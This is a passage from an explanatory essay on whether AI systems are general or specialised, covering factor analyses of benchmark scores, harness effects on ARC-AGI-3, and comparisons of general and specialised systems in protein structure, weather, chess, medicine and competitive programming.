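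Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a trend to each benchmark and analysing how far each model was above or below it, which reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead, which reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu's summary. Time and size therefore seem to explain part of the agreement but not most of it.

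Much of the rest could come from shared training. Suppose one company buys large sets of physics problems, legal questions and programming exercises, and its rival buys none. The first company's model will do better in all three subjects, even if nothing it learned in one helped with another. If many companies differed in this way, scores in the three subjects would be strongly correlated, yet each model could have only separate skills and fail at a fourth subject. Real developers also train on overlapping collections of web text, and they know which benchmarks customers look at. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their results were better evidence of general *achievement*, meaning what models have learned, than of general intelligence.

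Some of the models in these studies are also closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 openly available models, many of which were modified versions of a few base models. Who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture did. The best-fitting factor structure had a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. As models grew, better results on one benchmark could accompany worse results on another.

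In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) gives an example of correlation without generality. He generated 400 short random programs and let each one act in 256 artificial worlds, each a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. Every world rewarded a program for having 1s around it. The average correlation between worlds was 0.125, probably because some programs produced 1s wherever they were. In a second experiment, he reversed the reward in half of the worlds and let the programs observe their rewards. The correlation fell to 0.004.

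He also studied 23 programs from a 2015 competition in playing unfamiliar video games. On 245 levels from 49 games, the average correlation was 0.106 and one factor explained 22% of the variance. Different programs were good at different games, even though the competition was meant to encourage generality.

The law in Hernández-Orallo's title comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found that test scores had an average correlation of 0.78 in a low-ability group but 0.47 in a group of normal ability. General ability therefore seemed to matter less among more able people. Hernández-Orallo did not find this decline in correlation among the game-playing programs. When he gave the better programs harder levels, the correlation seemed to rise slightly, but he had too few programs to establish an opposite law.

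Krakauer does report a decline for language models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. However, the second figure is based on only four models, and Zhu's much larger and later sample shows little sign that the general factor has broken up.

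Krakauer also argues that specialisation lies beneath the general factor, because the correlations that remained after he removed the first component averaged −0.24. But removing a component in which five benchmarks have equal weight makes the remaining correlations average −0.25 whatever the models are like, so the method accounts for almost all of that result. The two pairs of benchmarks that stayed strongly positively correlated are more informative: advanced mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

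Some abilities may be less closely linked than the large studies suggest. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of language models in many languages, found that models strong on one test of language understanding were usually strong on another. Models strong in mathematics, common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to were not as consistently strong on other tests.

### Uneven profiles

AI models can have very uneven abilities even when their scores show a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on written questions and 10, 20 and 30 on the same questions shown as pictures. One factor explains all the differences between the models, but each model scores 60 points lower on the picture versions.

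Haznitrama and colleagues found a gap of this kind with tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, a player opens boxes to find a hidden token, and the next token is never in a box that has already contained one. The models had a full record of their earlier moves. Eleven people scored about 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with it. When the models had only pictures, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a written description, even though everything in the description was already in the picture.

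On the written tests, the best models matched or beat people. Written pattern puzzles were harder than pictorial ones for people but easier for the models. Two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do poorly in the same conditions as people. For the other eight, what people found easy was a poor guide to what the model could do. The human sample was small, and the size of these gaps may have changed because developers have since released stronger models.

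A model's performance can also vary from one attempt to the next. On an easy pictorial version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did well and sometimes failed almost completely. It averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose a more systematic way to describe a model's profile of abilities. They rate every question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning, attention or scientific knowledge it requires. They then plot the model's success rate against the questions' level on each scale. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

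This helps separate causes of failure that a benchmark score combines. A model may fail a history exam because it lacks historical knowledge or because it fails to use all the information in a long question. If it correctly answers short questions about obscure events but fails long questions about famous ones, a lack of knowledge is probably not the cause.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 models and 63 tasks. Newer models were generally better, but not on every scale. Knowledge depended heavily on a model's size, while models trained to reason were clearly better at logic, abstraction and inferring what people think. These profiles predict performance on a new task better than a single score does, as long as the 18 scales cover what the task requires. People chose the scales, so a profile can't reveal a weakness in an ability they left out.

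### Two scores for one model

A system's score can depend as much on what counts as part of the system as on the choice of tasks. ARC-AGI-3, the third in Chollet's puzzle series, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the foundation on 3 September, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it has available at each step.

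This software is called a *harness*. It describes the state of the game to the model and carries out the moves the model chooses. In a long game it may also select which earlier events remain in the model's input. A model can't play without a harness, so both figures measure the model and its harness together. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same harness. The 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do with a harness designed for it.

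Either result could be evidence of generality, depending on what the harness contributes. A harness that keeps track of a long history should also help with tasks such as bookkeeping or programming, while one that contains the rules of each game would help only with those games. Testers could find out which kind a harness is by keeping it unchanged and giving the system very different tasks.

The rise from less than 1% to more than 60% in under six months is strong evidence that current models can now do well on ARC-AGI-3, but weaker evidence about how quickly they learn. The games used for these scores are not public, but developers can train models on published games of the same type. A high score might therefore reflect extensive training on similar games or an ability to learn new rules quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

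### The case for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that developers should stop aiming for generality and propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) as the goal instead. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by a list of abilities, because there is no limit to the number of skills that would need testing.

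Their main argument for specialisation is that resources are limited. A system that devotes a fixed amount of energy to a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over many. If the number of tasks were infinite, the share for each would shrink to zero. They also argue that competition favours specialisation, because customers will abandon systems that are too expensive or inaccurate for the work they need.

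The resource argument works only if tasks have little in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks requires 9 units of training that is common to all of them and 1 unit specific to that task. A hundred specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one system that learned the common part once would need 109. If the tasks had nothing in common, the broad system would also need 1,000 units, and interference between tasks might make it worse than the specialists. The comparison therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap, which can't be inferred from the no-free-lunch theorems or from the fact that resources are limited.

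Speed of adaptation is a useful measure, but the result still depends on which tasks are chosen. Suppose system X learns one task in an hour and another in 100 hours, while system Y needs 10 hours for each. Y has the lower total, but X is better for someone who mostly needs the first task. As with Chollet's measure, a tester also has to decide which resources to count and how to allow for what the system already knows. Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to useful tasks but leave open how to define usefulness.

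Their proposal is less opposed to generality than it sounds, because a system that could quickly learn any human task, and many others, would be very adaptable. They reject the idea that one trained model should do everything well at once. They would rather use broad learning methods to produce specialised models and combine them into larger systems where necessary.

They also accept what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. They argue that developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. This claim should be testable by comparing the performance of specialised and broader systems.

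### Proteins and weather

Protein structure is Goldfeder and colleagues' main example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. In a blind contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of the chain's main atoms with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method (Jumper and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021).

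AlphaFold 2 beat other specialised systems in the contest, so its win does not show that a narrow system would beat an equally well-funded broad one. A language model can run AlphaFold as a tool, but AlphaFold still predicts the protein structure.

AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, is evidence that some extra breadth can help. It still can't do unrelated tasks such as summarising a report, but it also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, reported that it was more accurate than many tools designed for just one of these interactions. The same physics governs all of them, so much of what a model learns about one can help it predict the others.

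Weather forecasting has a similar history. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reported that GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. A later model, Aurora, trained on a wider mixture of data about the Earth, and its developers then adapted it separately to weather, air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. *A foundation model for the Earth system* (Bodnar et al., 2025) reported that Aurora outperformed operational forecasts in all four areas with far less computation.

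Aurora supports part of each side's case. Broad training gave its developers a good starting point for several forecasting tasks, but they still specialised the model for each one. This approach is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. Neither GraphCast nor Aurora has been compared on equal terms with a general language model, which would normally get tomorrow's forecast from a weather service.

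### Chess

Specialised chess programs are clearly stronger than language models, since none of the models in *ChessArena* could beat even an amateur-level program. A transformer can play well, however, when it is trained specifically on chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained one with only 270 million parameters on 10 million games, using Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, without searching through future moves. A much larger language model plays worse because chess is a tiny part of its training.

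A more general learning method has also beaten a more specialised program. Silver and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* reports that in 2018 AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the then-available version of the chess program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero's developers used the same method for all three games, whereas Stockfish evaluated positions using rules that people had refined over years. But AlphaZero's developers trained a separate network for each game, so each finished player was a specialist. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network to their program.

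### Medicine

Medical question answering is a fairer test because general and specialised language models can answer the same questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reports a score of 90.2% for GPT-4, with no change to its parameters.

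With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored about 82%, below Med-PaLM 2. It outscored Med-PaLM 2 only after the researchers gave it similar solved questions, asked it to reason step by step and combined several answers to each question. The solved questions came from the same collection as the test, so the complete system had some specialised support even though the model was general. The two models also came from different companies and probably used different amounts of computation.

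A later study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), avoided the second problem by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt separately for each model. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the medical language models were clearly better in 12.1% of comparisons, clearly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. Extra medical training therefore often failed to produce a better medical model, perhaps because the general models had already been trained on a lot of medical text.

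These tests consist mainly of exam questions. They don't establish that a general model can replace a system trained to find tumours in scans. The relevant data for that task is in images and hospital records rather than on the open web.

### Competitive programming

OpenAI's models provide another comparison. In 2024 the company trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming and added a procedure designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The resulting system, o1-ioi, split each problem into parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It ran the candidates on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and used a scoring rule to choose which to submit.

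The later model o3 used no procedure that people had designed for this contest. OpenAI generated about a thousand answers per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During its reasoning, o3 sometimes wrote a simple but slow program to check the output of a faster one, though no human had written a rule requiring this. El-Kishky and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported the results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

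| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Olympiad score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

The specialised system passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50.

The two systems differ in more than specialisation. The added training and procedure raised o1's Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 2,214, so specialising helped that model a great deal. OpenAI's next general model, o3, gained more than that, but it was newer, had more reinforcement learning, and had programming as one of the main subjects of its training. The result is good evidence that a specialised system can lose its lead within a year. But OpenAI didn't report a version of o3 specialised in the same way, so the result gives little reason to conclude that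 specialising o3 would have been useless.

Across these fields, general models do best when a task relies on language, reasoning or code, because their training data contains a lot of each. Specialised systems keep a large lead when a task depends on data that general models rarely see, or on doing a particular kind of calculation quickly. There is no sign that breadth carries a fixed performance penalty. A broader system can also outperform narrower ones within one field if the added tasks have enough in common, as AlphaFold 3 did.

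A specialised system can still be cheaper to use than a general one, even if it performs no better. For example, if a small model sorts invoices as well as a general model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the small one costs less to run. But someone has to build and maintain each specialised system, so this saving matters most for tasks that people repeat very often.

### The claim that AI is already general

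Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (*Nature*, 2026) that current language models already have general intelligence. They define this as enough breadth and depth across mental tasks, compared with individual people. No person is an expert in every subject, so they don't require a machine to be one. They also don't require it to be perfect, learn as people do or have a body.

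Their evidence is the range of things models can do, from performing at gold-medal level in mathematics to helping professionals write code. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, without inspecting their brains. We would need a reason to apply a stricter standard to machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article as a sign of how confused the term AGI has become. They also deny that language alone is sufficient for intelligence, and mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. An adult can usually do this, but a language model without a robot can't. Chen and colleagues could reply that a paralysed person would fail too. The coffee test is therefore a fair objection to the claim that AI can do everything people do, but not to a claim limited to mental tasks.

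Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, objects more broadly to arguments from performance. He lists 23 conditions that he thinks any general intelligence must meet, drawing on anthropology, law and economics as well as AI research. One is that a system's symbols must be connected to something beyond other symbols. He argues that better benchmark scores are not evidence that a model meets these conditions, because existing benchmarks don't test for all of them.

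That is a good reason to want different tests, but a less convincing reason to discount what models already do. Bakshi does offer five predictions that could turn out to be false. Still, a wide enough set of tests should reveal any failures that a missing condition causes, and a condition that never affects performance has no bearing on generality in the sense of how many kinds of task a system can perform.

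Chen and colleagues' argument is strongest for work that a person could finish in one sitting at a keyboard. Few people could match a leading model across law, medicine, programming and a dozen languages. The argument is weaker for work that depends on learning over months. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard, and an employee with that limitation would need to be briefed again each day. Software can give the model notes from earlier sessions, which help with recorded facts but much less with skills that improve through practice.
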